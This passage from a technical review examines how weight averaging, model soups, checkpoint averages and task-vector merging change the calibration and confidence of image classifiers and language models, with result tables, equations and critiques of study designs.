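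They also temperature-scaled the 20 models before combining them, which did not change the accuracy of the soup or the ensemble. Dividing a network's logits by $T$ is the same as dividing its last layer's weights and biases by $T$, so an engineer can build the temperature into the weights before averaging. Models that differ only in seed probably need similar temperatures. If they do, averaging the scaled models is about the same as averaging the original models and then dividing the soup's logits by the members' typical temperature. That temperature corrects the soup's confidence only if the soup has the same gap between confidence and accuracy as its members.

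The ensemble's improvement shows that the soup had room to improve, because the same 20 models had calibration error that ensembling removed. It also shows that the soup's logits differed from the average of its members' logits, since otherwise the two methods would have had the same ECE. If the members were overconfident, as modern classifiers often are, the soup's confidence must have risen about as much as its accuracy. This could happen if the logit for the favoured answer peaks between the members' weights, which would make the soup's logit higher than the ensemble's.

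Soups are very accurate on unusual images. On the five altered test sets, the uniform soup of 72 CLIP models slightly beat the ensemble and beat the member most accurate on ImageNet by 3.6 percentage points. In a larger experiment, a greedy soup of 14 models based on ViT-G, a very large image classifier, averaged 85.02% accuracy on such sets, compared with 84.38% for the single model that did best on held-out data and 84.33% for a greedily chosen ensemble. Ramé and colleagues also found that weight averages matched or slightly beat ensembles on PACS, a collection of images in several styles. These results are a reasonable basis for choosing a soup for its accuracy on unfamiliar images, but they are not evidence that its confidence is well calibrated.

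### Networks aligned before merging

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, merged networks that started from different random weights. They first reordered one network's neurons to match the other's, as Kiss and colleagues later did. If a permutation matrix $P$ reorders the outputs of layer $\ell$, the network computes the same function as long as the next layer's inputs are reordered to match:

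$$W'_\ell = P W_\ell, \qquad b'_\ell = P b_\ell, \qquad W'_{\ell+1} = W_{\ell+1} P^{\top}$$

The algorithm reorders the units within each layer of the second network to bring its weights as close as possible to the first network's. Finding the best order for all layers at once is computationally intractable, so the algorithm takes one layer at a time, finds the best order for its units while holding the other layers fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. This takes seconds or minutes and needs no data. The engineer then averages the two sets of weights as usual.

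Alignment doesn't always remove the error barrier between the networks. For two ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, it lowered the barrier by 67%, and the merged network was 51.01% accurate. An earlier alignment method gave 1.38% accuracy, only slightly better than averaging without alignment.

Ainsworth and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into two parts. The first contained 20% of the examples from classes 0–49 and 80% of those from classes 50–99, and the second contained the rest. They trained one network on each part, then aligned and merged the two networks. The merged network had a lower test loss than either input but wasn't more accurate, and it was less accurate than an ensemble of the two or a network trained on all the data. In the calibration plots, it was much better calibrated than either input and about as well calibrated as the ensemble, which needs twice the memory and computation.

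The lopsided data may account for some of this improvement. The first network saw each class in the second half four times as often as each class in the first half. If its logits reflect those frequencies, they favour the common classes by about log 4, or 1.39. The second network has the opposite bias, so the two cancel if the merge behaves roughly like an average of logits. Twenty CLIP models trained on the same images have no opposite biases to cancel.

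Another of their experiments shows that lopsided classes aren't necessary. They trained 32 small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, giving each a random half of the training images. The merged network was again much better calibrated than its members and close to an ensemble of all 32. They also merged five MNIST networks that differed in random seed, and for these they give figures:

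| | Training loss | Training accuracy | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate networks | 0.0000 | 100% | 0.111–0.153 | 98.54–98.71% |
| Merged network | 0.0141 | 99.52% | 0.073 | 98.31% |

The merged network made more mistakes than any of its members, yet its test loss was 43% below their average. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy and comes almost entirely from mistakes, a single network's loss is about 9.2 per mistake, so it typically gave the correct digit a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The merged network's loss is at most 4.3 per mistake, which corresponds to a probability of at least about 1 in 74. The merge therefore improved the loss by making the network less confident in its mistakes.

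### Averages along one training run

A third kind of average combines successive versions of a single network. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* introduced, gives equal weight to networks saved at intervals late in training. An exponential moving average (EMA) is updated throughout training and gives more weight to recent versions:

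$$\theta^{\text{EMA}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta^{\text{EMA}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

*Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx, 2024) measured the calibration of EMAs on image classifiers. Each entry in the next table gives the average of three runs for ordinary training, then for the EMA. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

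| Network and images | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.5% → 95.0% | 0.036 → 0.020 | 0.020 → 0.010 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 75.8% → 76.3% | 0.118 → 0.095 | 0.047 → 0.031 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 70.6% → 70.5% | 0.206 → 0.081 | 0.122 → 0.036 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 79.3% → 80.1% | 0.064 → 0.062 | 0.056 → 0.034 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 63.7% → 65.8% | 0.126 → 0.089 | 0.034 → 0.036 |

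The EMA had a lower ECE in all five cases, by amounts ranging from 3% for the WideResNet to 61% for VGG-16. In four of them it was still better calibrated after temperature scaling, so its advantage was more than a uniform reduction in confidence.

Averaging may not explain all of the improvement in calibration. Morales-Brotons and colleagues stopped each EMA at its lowest validation loss, which always came before three-quarters of the planned training, but trained the ordinary networks to the end. Networks tend to become more overconfident late in training, so stopping early may have lowered the ECE by itself. The stopping point evidently matters, because EMAs stopped at the lowest loss were better calibrated than EMAs stopped at the highest accuracy. The calibration results don't include a comparison with ordinary networks stopped at the same point, which would help separate the effect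 of averaging from that of stopping early.

The EMAs also disagreed less with one another. On CIFAR-100, two ordinary ResNet-18 networks from separate runs gave different answers on 18.8% of test images, and two EMAs on 11.7%, although their error rates were almost the same (22.4% and 21.9%). Sending every image on which two networks disagree to a human reviewer could therefore catch at most 84% of the first network's mistakes with ordinary networks (18.8/22.4) and 53% with EMAs (11.7/21.9). On Tiny-ImageNet, the limit falls from 86% to 46%. In these experiments, the EMAs were better calibrated, but their disagreements were less useful for finding errors.

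This may also explain a result from the ViT-G experiment, where Wortsman and colleagues saved long and short moving averages of each run's weights. The long averages generally made the best single models, but the short ones made better soups and ensembles. A long average may already have removed some of the differences between runs that make combining them useful.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured calibration and confidence ranking for SWA in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*. The next table again lists ordinary training first.

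| Network and images | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 94.3% → 94.1% | 0.038 → 0.011 | 0.901 → 0.938 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 95.9% → 96.3% | 0.025 → 0.011 | 0.931 → 0.956 |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-100 | 73.3% → 75.6% | 0.150 → 0.044 | 0.849 → 0.867 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 80.8% → 82.0% | 0.071 → 0.071 | 0.885 → 0.897 |

Confidence ranking improved in all four cases, including the one where the ECE stayed the same, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that many popular calibration methods make ranking worse. As with the EMAs, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of averaging, because the SWA runs used a different learning-rate schedule from the ordinary ones.

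Zhu and colleagues also applied the uniform and greedy soup recipes to networks saved late in one ResNet110 training run. On CIFAR-10, the uniform average had a higher AUROC (0.937 against 0.931), while the greedy average was slightly more accurate (94.68% against 94.52%). The pattern on CIFAR-100 was the same but weaker. The differences are small, but they suggest that choosing members by accuracy alone can slightly lower AUROC.

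Both studies found almost no change in ECE for the WideResNet on CIFAR-100. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the SWA network, with 82.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.071, could have had an average confidence of about 89% or about 75%. In the EMA study, temperature scaling reduced the averaged network's ECE by 45% and the ordinary network's by 12%. Averaging therefore changed the WideResNet's confidence, even though its ECE before scaling was almost the same.

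### Why the results conflict

The overconfidence of the input networks limits how much averaging can improve calibration, but it doesn't determine whether averaging helps. The two largest absolute reductions in ECE came from the two worst-calibrated networks, VGG-16 and ResNet110 on CIFAR-100. But the CIFAR-10 networks, which started with an ECE below 0.04, improved about as much in proportion, by 44% to 71%. The networks that Kiss and colleagues merged had a similar ECE at epoch 60 and at the end of training, but merging halved it only at epoch 60.

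Averaging can improve calibration by lowering confidence. If the ResNet110 networks on CIFAR-100 were overconfident in every bin, SWA lowered their average confidence from 88.3% to 80.0% and raised their accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. Under the same assumption, the EMA of VGG-16 lowered confidence from 91.1% to 78.6% and barely changed accuracy. Most or all of the improvement in calibration therefore came from lower confidence, as it did for the merged MNIST networks.

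The distance between the averaged models could explain why some merges lower confidence and others don't. Networks trained from different random weights still have somewhat different features after alignment. Where matched neurons respond to different things, averaging weakens both signals and shrinks the logits, much as a temperature above 1 would. Halving a logit gap of 2.2, for example, lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.75. CLIP models fine-tuned from the same weights have closely matching features, so averaging them keeps the signals strong. If so, part of the calibration gain in *Git Re-Basin* is a side effect of an imperfect merge, which would also explain why accuracy didn't improve. This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies tested it directly. One test would be to measure average confidence at points along the line between two networks.

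This explanation doesn't cover averages of checkpoints from one run, because those checkpoints are close together. The lower confidence of these averages probably depends more on when training stops. Averaging smooths out the noise of a high learning rate, so the average can reach good performance before the final phase of training, when confidence tends to climb. The 20 CLIP models that Wortsman and colleagues averaged had all finished training.

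An EMA can also lower confidence because, in a short run, it still contains much of the network's starting weights. With $\alpha = 0.995$, those weights make up 64% of the average after about 90 steps. *Weight Averaging at Small Budgets Confounds Formula-Labeled Pretraining in Microstructure-Property Regression* (2026) shows the effect in networks that predict physical properties of materials. For one starting checkpoint, the EMA's predictions rose by only 0.64 for each unit of increase in the true value, compared with 0.97 for the final weights. The study didn't involve classifiers, but a classifier's logits could shrink in the same way, and its confidence would then be low because the network was partly untrained.

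Differences in training data are the remaining candidate. In *LT-Soups*, Aminbeidokhti, Roy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP models on subsets of a class-imbalanced dataset, each with a different degree of imbalance. They then merged the models and retrained the final layer on all the data. On a version of Tiny-ImageNet, the final model had an ECE of 0.014 after temperature scaling, compared with 0.020 for one ordinary fine-tuned model. The NLL fell from 1.25 to 0.97 on rare classes but only from 0.63 to 0.59 on common ones.

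This is the closest contrast to the soup of 20 CLIP models, and it suggests that varied data can help calibration even when the members share a starting point. However, retraining the final layer may have improved calibration, the experiment used a single random seed, and the calibration results include no ordinary soup. Varied data also isn't necessary, since averaging weights along a single training run improves calibration without it.

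### Language models and unfamiliar data

There is little evidence on whether averaged language models are well calibrated. Several recent studies average the weights of language models, but mostly to improve performance. For example, *EMA Without the Lag* (Block and Zhang, 2025) corrects the tendency of an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights to lag behind training, and reports better results on standard benchmarks after fine-tuning.

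The closest result to a calibration measurement from 2026 concerns pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares averages of late checkpoints using bits per byte, a form of NLL. Over five repeated training runs, an EMA of checkpoints was 0.0011 bits per byte better than the final weights, and a longer, SWA-style average was 0.0008 worse. NLL reflects both calibration and the ability to predict the text, so with a change this small, next-token calibration is unlikely to have improved much unless predictions became worse in some other way. The results may differ from those for image classifiers because a language model in pre-training usually sees most of its text only a few times, so it has less opportunity to become overconfident about memorised examples.

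The distance between the averaged models matters for language models too. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that averages of separately pre-trained models scored close to random guessing on benchmarks, whereas averages of models that had continued training from a shared pre-trained model slightly outperformed ensembles. Averaging can still fail when models share a starting point. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 32 copies of the language model T5-large to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using widely varying learning rates, the best copy scored 61.7 and the uniform soup scored 0, which is chance level. A greedy soup scored 62.7. These scores measure performance, and a soup that performs well could still be badly calibrated.

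*LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) found that averaging the predictions of several fine-tuned language models consistently improved accuracy and ECE. On several datasets, though, NLL rose sharply. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, prevented this, but ensembling alone did not. Testing a weight average of the same models would show whether the CLIP result carries over to language, but few such comparisons have been published. *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2024) comes close, with calibration tests of LLaMA-2-7B on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, but its method draws several sets of weights from around an average.

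Researchers have also studied calibration under distribution shift much less than accuracy. The EMA and SWA results above come from test images of the same kind as the training images. Soups gain the most accuracy on unfamiliar images, where overconfidence would also do the most harm, so the lack of calibration measurements there is a serious gap.

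## What happens to confidence when models with different skills are merged?

Merging models that have different skills usually lowers accuracy. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image-classification tasks, including reading house numbers and recognising traffic signs. The eight specialists averaged 89.9% accuracy on their own tasks, and a task-arithmetic merge of them averaged 70.4%. For the merged model to stay as well calibrated as the specialists, its average confidence would also have to fall by about 20 percentage points. Task arithmetic does not ensure this, because adding task vectors can raise or lower confidence without a matching change in accuracy.

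### How scaling changes the logits

If a merge stays close to the starting weights $\theta_0$, each logit depends roughly linearly on the merge coefficient:

$$f(x,\ \theta_0 + \lambda\tau) \approx f(x, \theta_0) + \lambda\,\nabla f(x,\theta_0)\cdot\tau$$

Suppose the base model favours the correct one of two answers by a logit gap of 0.5, and the specialist favours it by 4.5, so fine-tuning has added 4. At $\lambda = 0.3$ the gap is 1.7 and the confidence is 0.85. The answer stays the same at higher values of $\lambda$, but the confidence rises to 0.989 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.998 at $\lambda = 1.5$.

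When several tasks are merged, each of the other task vectors adds its own term, which may support the right answer, oppose it or have little effect. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaMerging*, found that task arithmetic on eight tasks was most accurate at $\lambda = 0.3$. This merge contains less than a third of each specialist's weight change, so it is probably less confident than the specialist on that specialist's own task, but the drop in confidence may not match the drop in accuracy.

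Large coefficients carry the opposite risk, overconfidence. Yoshida and colleagues multiplied each task vector by factors from 0 to 3 and tested it without merging in the others. Accuracy stayed high across a broad range of factors below 1 but fell above 1. At a factor of 3, the models were less accurate than the original CLIP on all eight tasks. If the logits keep growing as the factor rises from 1 to 3, as the linear formula predicts, the model becomes more confident while it makes more mistakes. Multiplying a language model's instruction-tuning vector by more than 1 is the same operation.

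Khan and colleagues directly measured how merging affects confidence, which few studies have done. They used TIES to merge four specialist versions of Laya, keeping the largest 20% of each task vector. Each task vector is the difference between a specialist and a version of Laya with general fine-tuning, which is also the baseline for the accuracy changes below.

| Merge coefficient | Share of specialists' gains kept | Change in general accuracy | ECE |
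|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | +1.1 points | 0.028 |
| 1.0 | 64% | +1.5 points | 0.032 |
| 1.5 | 76% | +1.1 points | 0.040 |

General accuracy hardly changed from the first row to the last, but the ECE rose by 43%, probably because the merged models became more overconfident. An engineer who chose the coefficient that kept the most gains would pick the worst calibrated of these three merges. The starting point also mattered. When the task vectors started from Laya's original weights, the ECE at $\lambda = 1$ was 0.043, and the merge kept a similar share of the gains (60%).

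### Why activations can shrink

The previous section suggested that imperfectly matched features weaken one another in a merge. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) measured this by merging networks that had started from different random weights, after aligning their neurons. The merged network's activations varied less and less across inputs in deeper layers, an effect the paper calls variance collapse.

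A short calculation explains how it begins. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the inputs to a matched pair of first-layer neurons, before the activation function. The merged neuron receives their average. If both have the same variance and their correlation is $\rho$, then

$$\text{Var}\Bigl(\frac{X_1+X_2}{2}\Bigr) = \frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\text{Var}(X_1)$$

Merging perfectly matched neurons would preserve the variance of their activations. Jordan and colleagues found a typical correlation of about 0.4 between matched neurons, which removes 30% of the variance. If every layer lost as much, 3% would remain after ten layers. They note that this calculation isn't rigorous beyond the first layer, but their measurements show the same pattern. In a 35-layer network, the variance was almost zero by the end. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, it fell more than tenfold.

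A network whose last activations hardly vary outputs nearly the same probabilities for every input, so its confidence is a poor guide to which answers are right. A temperature below 1 would not solve this, because it scales up the constant part of the logits along with the little signal that remains. REPAIR instead rescales and shifts each neuron's activations so that their mean and standard deviation match the averages from the two original networks. For the ResNet50 networks, this lowered the error barrier from 76% to 20%. It should also restore much of the lost confidence, but the error barrier measures only accuracy.

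Specialists fine-tuned from the same starting point have much better matched features, but merging them still loses signal. *MAGIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines how far a task vector moves each layer's features from the base model's, and gives two reasons why it moves them less after a merge. First, the average of several vectors is never longer than their average length. The average of eight perpendicular task vectors of equal length is only 35% as long as each one. Second, a task vector has most effect on the kind of data that produced it. A vector for traffic signs barely changes the features of a satellite photograph, so it adds length to the merged vector but little signal for that photograph. Replacing one layer's merged task vector with the relevant specialist's moved that layer's features further from the base model's.

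Smaller features don't always mean smaller logits. CLIP, the model in most of these experiments, scores an answer by the angle between an image's features and those of a text label, so shrinking all the final features equally would leave its confidence unchanged. Merging lowers CLIP's confidence by changing the features' direction, for example by making the specialist's contribution small relative to the base model's.

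### Why shared knowledge can count several times

Adding task vectors can also make some signals too strong. Li, Peng and colleagues analyse this in *When Shared Knowledge Hurts* (2026) using the singular value decomposition, which splits a layer's weight change into components. Each component maps one input direction to one output direction, and its singular value measures the strength of that mapping.

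Let $a_i^r$ be the part of task $i$'s weight change that acts along the merged model's output direction $r$. When one adds the weight changes of $K$ tasks, the merge scales task $i$'s response in that direction by

$$s_i^r = 1 + \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\langle a_j^r, a_i^r\rangle}{\lVert a_i^r\rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 preserves the specialist's response. If the other specialists have learned something similar, the inner products are positive and the value exceeds 1. If all eight specialists contain the same component, the sum contains it eight times, and multiplying by $\lambda = 0.3$ leaves it 2.4 times as strong as in any one specialist. A component that only one specialist has ends up at 0.3 times its original strength, so no single coefficient can correct both.

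Li and colleagues found this inflation in real merges of eight CLIP specialists, mostly in the few strongest components. Several other merging methods inflated some components and shrank others. Their remedy, Singular Value Calibration, multiplies each singular value by

$$\gamma^r = \frac{K}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max(\alpha,\ s_i^r)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a small floor that prevents extreme corrections. In the example, $\gamma^r$ is 1/8 for the shared component and the merge recovers its original strength. The method needs neither data nor training. It raised the average accuracy of task arithmetic from 68.9% to 81.9% on eight tasks and from 46.4% to 63.1% on fourteen.

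Despite its name, the method corrects singular values rather than confidence, but the problem it corrects could well cause overconfidence. Cross-entropy training tends to enlarge every specialist's logits. If this enlargement comes partly from the same components in each specialist, adding the task vectors counts it several times. Comparing a merge's average confidence before and after rescaling the singular values would test this.

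### Why overconfident specialists can merge better

The specialists' confidence also affects the merge. Yoshida and colleagues varied it with label smoothing. With $K$ options and smoothing strength $\alpha$, label smoothing sets the target probability to $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$ for the correct answer and $\alpha/K$ for each of the others. For ten options and $\alpha = 0.1$, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01, and a network matches them exactly when the correct answer's logit is 4.5 higher than each of the others. At $\alpha = 0.01$, this gap is 6.9. Without smoothing, a larger gap always lowers the loss.

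In calibration curves averaged over the eight tasks, specialists trained without smoothing were strongly overconfident, those trained with $\alpha = 0.01$ were well calibrated, and those trained with $\alpha = 0.1$ were underconfident. The accuracy of the merged models fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose, so merging well-calibrated specialists produced less accurate models than merging overconfident ones.

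The next table gives average accuracies for the smaller of two CLIP versions. TSVM, Iso-CTS and WUDI-Merging are newer methods for reducing interference between task vectors. The last column shows the effect of DisTaC, which treats the low-confidence specialists before the merge.

| | No smoothing | Smoothing of 0.1 | Smoothing of 0.1, then DisTaC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, unmerged | 89.9% | 89.8% | – |
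| Task arithmetic | 70.4% | 51.0% | 63.6% |
| TIES | 74.0% | 54.5% | 68.7% |
| TSVM | 83.3% | 60.7% | 81.5% |
| Iso-CTS | 81.0% | 72.5% | 69.0% |
| WUDI-Merging | 85.5% | 38.0% | 73.8% |

Smoothing did not harm the individual specialist models, but it severely reduced accuracy when they were merged. WUDI-Merging went from the most accurate method in the table to the least accurate. Mixup and focal loss, two other training techniques that lower confidence, had similar effects.

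To explain this, Yoshida and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a single step on a loss that is quadratic near the starting weights. Let $g_i$ and $H_i$ be the gradient and curvature of task $i$'s cross-entropy there. Ordinary fine-tuning gives the task vector $-H_i^{-1}g_i$. Adding a penalty on confidence, with weight $\mu_i$ and gradient $b_i$, changes it to approximately

$$\tau_i \approx -H_i^{-1}g_i - \mu_i H_i^{-1}b_i$$

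The second term may not point in a direction that lowers cross-entropy on any task. In a merge, each task also receives the penalty terms from all the others. Yoshida and colleagues prove that, unless these terms happen to be harmless, some choice of coefficients gives the merged model a higher loss than it would have without the penalties.

The proof shows that harm is possible, but it doesn't explain a 20-point drop in accuracy, because it concerns cross-entropy, which low confidence can raise without causing more mistakes. A simpler explanation is that smoothing shrinks the gap between the logits of the top answer and its rivals, which makes the answer easier to overturn. If interference from other task vectors shifts the logits by 5, it overturns an answer with a gap of 4.5 but not one with a gap of 6.9. This explanation requires smoothing to shrink the gaps more than it shrinks the interference,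 since the interfering specialists also had smoothed targets.

When Wortsman and colleagues made a soup from temperature-scaled CLIP models, its accuracy was the same as the original soup's, so high confidence at the output can't be what protects a merge. How the weights produce that confidence must matter, and DisTaC accordingly retrains the weights.

It does so by distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to match the outputs of another, the teacher. Here both start as the same low-confidence specialist. For each unlabelled image, training minimises

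$$\text{KL}\bigl(\text{softmax}(z_{\text{teacher}})\ \|\ \text{softmax}(z_{\text{student}}/10)\bigr)$$

Training divides the student's logits by ten, so the student can match the teacher only by making them ten times as large. Engineers then use the student without this division. For a two-option answer, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of 2.2 between the logits, so a perfect match would give a gap of 22. Training lasts only 500 steps, and a penalty keeps the weights near their starting values. Most of the fall in entropy came in the first 100 steps, with almost no loss of accuracy. The procedure took about three seconds per task on two GPUs.

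DisTaC recovered more than half of the lost accuracy for six of the seven merging methods that Yoshida and colleagues tried on this CLIP version. It made Iso-CTS worse on this version but improved it on the larger one.

Results were much less consistent for language models. Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned two RoBERTa models and Llama 2 on four language-understanding tasks, then merged the resulting versions of each model. Relative to the specialists' own accuracy, the low-confidence models merged better than the ordinary ones in five of twelve comparisons. With TIES, for example, using low-confidence models raised RoBERTa-base's score from 74.8% to 79.1% but lowered Llama 2's from 80.7% to 47.5%. The preference for overconfident specialists is therefore well supported for CLIP but doubtful elsewhere.

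Yoshida and colleagues advise engineers to merge overconfident specialists and then calibrate the result, for example by temperature scaling. The reasoning is sound, because temperature scaling can correct overconfidence later but can't restore correct answers. But they report calibration curves only for the specialists, so their results don't show whether the merged models are overconfident or whether one temperature would suit all eight tasks. A merge that inflates shared components and shrinks private ones could easily be overconfident on one task and underconfident on another.

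### Choosing coefficients by entropy

AdaMerging uses the merged model's confidence to set the merge coefficients. It gives each task vector its own coefficient, or one for every layer, and adjusts them by gradient descent to minimise the average entropy of the outputs on unlabelled test data:

$$\min_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \sum_{x \in \text{task } k} H\Bigl(f\bigl(x,\ \theta_0+\textstyle\sum_j \lambda_j\tau_j\bigr)\Bigr)$$

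On eight tasks, Yang and colleagues reached 80.1% average accuracy with it, compared with 69.1% for task arithmetic and 88.9% for one model trained on all eight tasks together. They justify the objective by showing that images with lower entropy tend to have lower loss.

That correlation compares different images under one model, so it is a finding about how confidence ranks images. AdaMerging has to compare different merges on the same images, where the correlation may not hold. A merge that doubled every logit would have lower entropy but make the same mistakes, and larger coefficients can have much the same effect because they enlarge the logits. The method therefore rewards overconfidence as well as accuracy. Because it adjusts only a few coefficients, it has less room to inflate confidence than a method that adjusts thousands of weights, and the 11-point gain shows that much of the fall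 in entropy came from better answers.

Direct measurements of AdaMerging's calibration are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from test-time adaptation, the technique that inspired it, in which a deployed model keeps adjusting its own weights to lower the entropy of its predictions. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) tested one method, TENT, on CIFAR-10 images with added noise. Growing overconfidence tripled the calibration error, which kept rising as adaptation continued. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) reports that minimising entropy raised confidence most steeply on the most heavily corrupted images, where errors are most common. AdaMerging might have the same effect on a smaller scale, and checking this by measuring its ECE before and after the coefficients are adjusted would take little compute.

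Entropy-guided merging is spreading. *The Mean is the Mirage* (2026) applies it to medical-imaging models, on the grounds that lower entropy goes with lower error. *SyMerge* (2024) instead trains the merging coefficients and one layer for each task so that the merged model reproduces the specialists' predictions. This gives the merged model an external target, but if the specialists are overconfident, the merged model may be too.

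### Choosing models by their uncertainty

Uncertainty can also help decide which models to merge. In *UQ-Merge*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and tried to exclude the overconfident ones. They ran each model several times on the same question, with small disturbances made by rotating or shifting the image, adding a random prompt to the text and switching off parts of the attention mechanism. The uncertainty score is the disagreement term from the entropy identity, but it compares disturbed runs of one model rather than the separately trained models of an ensemble.

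The procedure adds models one at a time, from most to least uncertain, averages the weights after each addition, and stops when the merged model's score stops falling. It stopped at seven models, and the merged model averaged 56.0% on seven test sets not used in the selection. Merging all ten gave about 54%. Adding the least uncertain models first gave 54.3%, and ordering the models by accuracy was also worse.

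| Models merged | Uncertainty score | Accuracy on held-out test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2120 | 47.1% |
| 4 | 0.0487 | 54.2% |
| 7 | 0.0395 | 56.0% |
| 8 | 0.0395 | 55.6% |
| 10 | 0.0368 | 54.1% |

The stopping point depended on a rise of only 0.00004 in the score when the eighth model joined. The score then fell again, so a slightly different sample of questions might have led to a merge of all ten. The table also shows that averaging weakens this signal, since the score fell by four-fifths from one model to seven, far more than the error rate did.

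Qu and colleagues exclude models they regard as overconfident, whereas Yoshida and colleagues recommend them. These findings are compatible because the two studies measure different things. Qu and colleagues measure how much a model's answers change under disturbance on questions that all ten models answer, and a model may be stable on these because it keeps giving the same wrong answers. Yoshida and colleagues measure each specialist's confidence on the task it learned. Neither study tests whether the chosen models' confidence matches their accuracy after the merge.

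*BD-Merging* (Xie and Lyu, 2026) chooses new coefficients for every input. It adds an output layer that produces an amount of evidence $e_c \geq 0$ for each of $C$ classes. With $S = C + \sum_c e_c$, the probability of class $c$ is $(e_c+1)/S$ and the uncertainty is $C/S$. With no evidence for any of three classes, each has a probability of 1/3 and the uncertainty is 1. If two of them have evidence of 13.5 each and the third has none, those two have probabilities of 0.48 each and the uncertainty is 0.1. The layer can thus distinguish an unfamiliar image from one that strongly resembles two classes, which a single probability can't do.

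The method then compares each image's evidence with that of similar images. A small network, the router, learns from these comparisons how much of each task vector to use for each image. On eight tasks, the merged model was 87.2% accurate, falling to 78.8% when a fifth of the test images had random corruptions such as fog or blur. Layer-wise AdaMerging scored 74.3% and 64.5% on the same tests. Replacing the router with fixed coefficients reduced accuracy more than removing any other part of the method.

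Xie and Lyu describe part of their training loss as calibrating uncertainty, but they report accuracy and not ECE. The evidence layer trains without labels, so its uncertainty is not directly fitted to the error rate, and the router's loss favors low entropy, as AdaMerging's does. On four tasks that were not part of the merge, BD-Merging was 55.0% accurate and AdaMerging 49.8%, both below the original CLIP's 57.0%. Unfamiliar tasks like these are where one would most want a merged model's confidence to fall.

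### Training length and the missing measurements

Training the specialists for longer probably affects a merge's confidence in two opposing ways. It tends to make the specialists more confident, which helped the CLIP merges, but it also lengthens their task vectors, which hurts. Yoshida and colleagues lengthened the vectors by raising the learning rate tenfold, which made them five to seven times as long after the same number of steps. Including one such vector among eight lowered the accuracy of task arithmetic from 70.4% to 63.6%, and that of WUDI-Merging from 85.5% to 49.2%.

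The longest task vector dominates the sum. If two perpendicular task vectors differ in length by a factor of six, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the longer one and 0.16 with the shorter one. The merged model might therefore have high confidence on one task and low confidence on the other. Yoshida and colleagues recommend shrinking the long vector to the average length of the rest and using distillation to restore the corresponding model's accuracy, which brought the two methods back to 70.0% and 84.4%. A study that varied training length and recorded the merged model's average confidence would show which of the two effects is larger.

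Such studies are rare because methods for merging specialists are usually judged by average accuracy on the eight CLIP tasks, sometimes extended to 14 or 20. Methods with "calibration" in their names are judged this way too. Cho and colleagues, for example, report that ESCal raises task arithmetic's accuracy from 69.1% to 87.5%. In the 20-task version that *FEATCAL* uses, the specialists average 93.1% and task arithmetic 70.3%. That merged model would get the same score whether its average confidence was 90%, which would make its ECE at least 0.197, or 70%, in which case its ECE could be close to zero.

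## Does mixing a tuned language model with its base restore calibration?

Mixing a tuned language model with its base version can restore much of the calibration lost in tuning, at least when confidence is measured as the probability the model gives an answer on a multiple-choice test. But in the merges that Hu and colleagues tested, instruction following and scores on a toxicity test fell, sometimes steeply after mixing in only a tenth of the base model. Evidence about confidence that a model states in words or reaches after long reasoning is more limited and less favourable.

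### How tuning damages calibration

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then tune it to follow instructions and hold conversations, usually first with example answers and then with human preferences or automatic rewards. Hu and colleagues compared eight base models with their official tuned versions on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with up to ten options each. Each entry lists the base model first.

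| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% → 14.2% | 0.07 → 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% → 29.8% | 0.02 → 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% → 39.8% | 0.02 → 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% → 47.8% | 0.04 → 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% → 28.1% | 0.06 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% → 32.8% | 0.04 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% → 43.1% | 0.06 → 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7% → 37.7% | 0.06 → 0.19 |

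Accuracy changed by at most five points and fell in half the models. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in all of them, about threefold for Llama and at least fivefold for the others, because the models became more confident. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90% with little change in accuracy.

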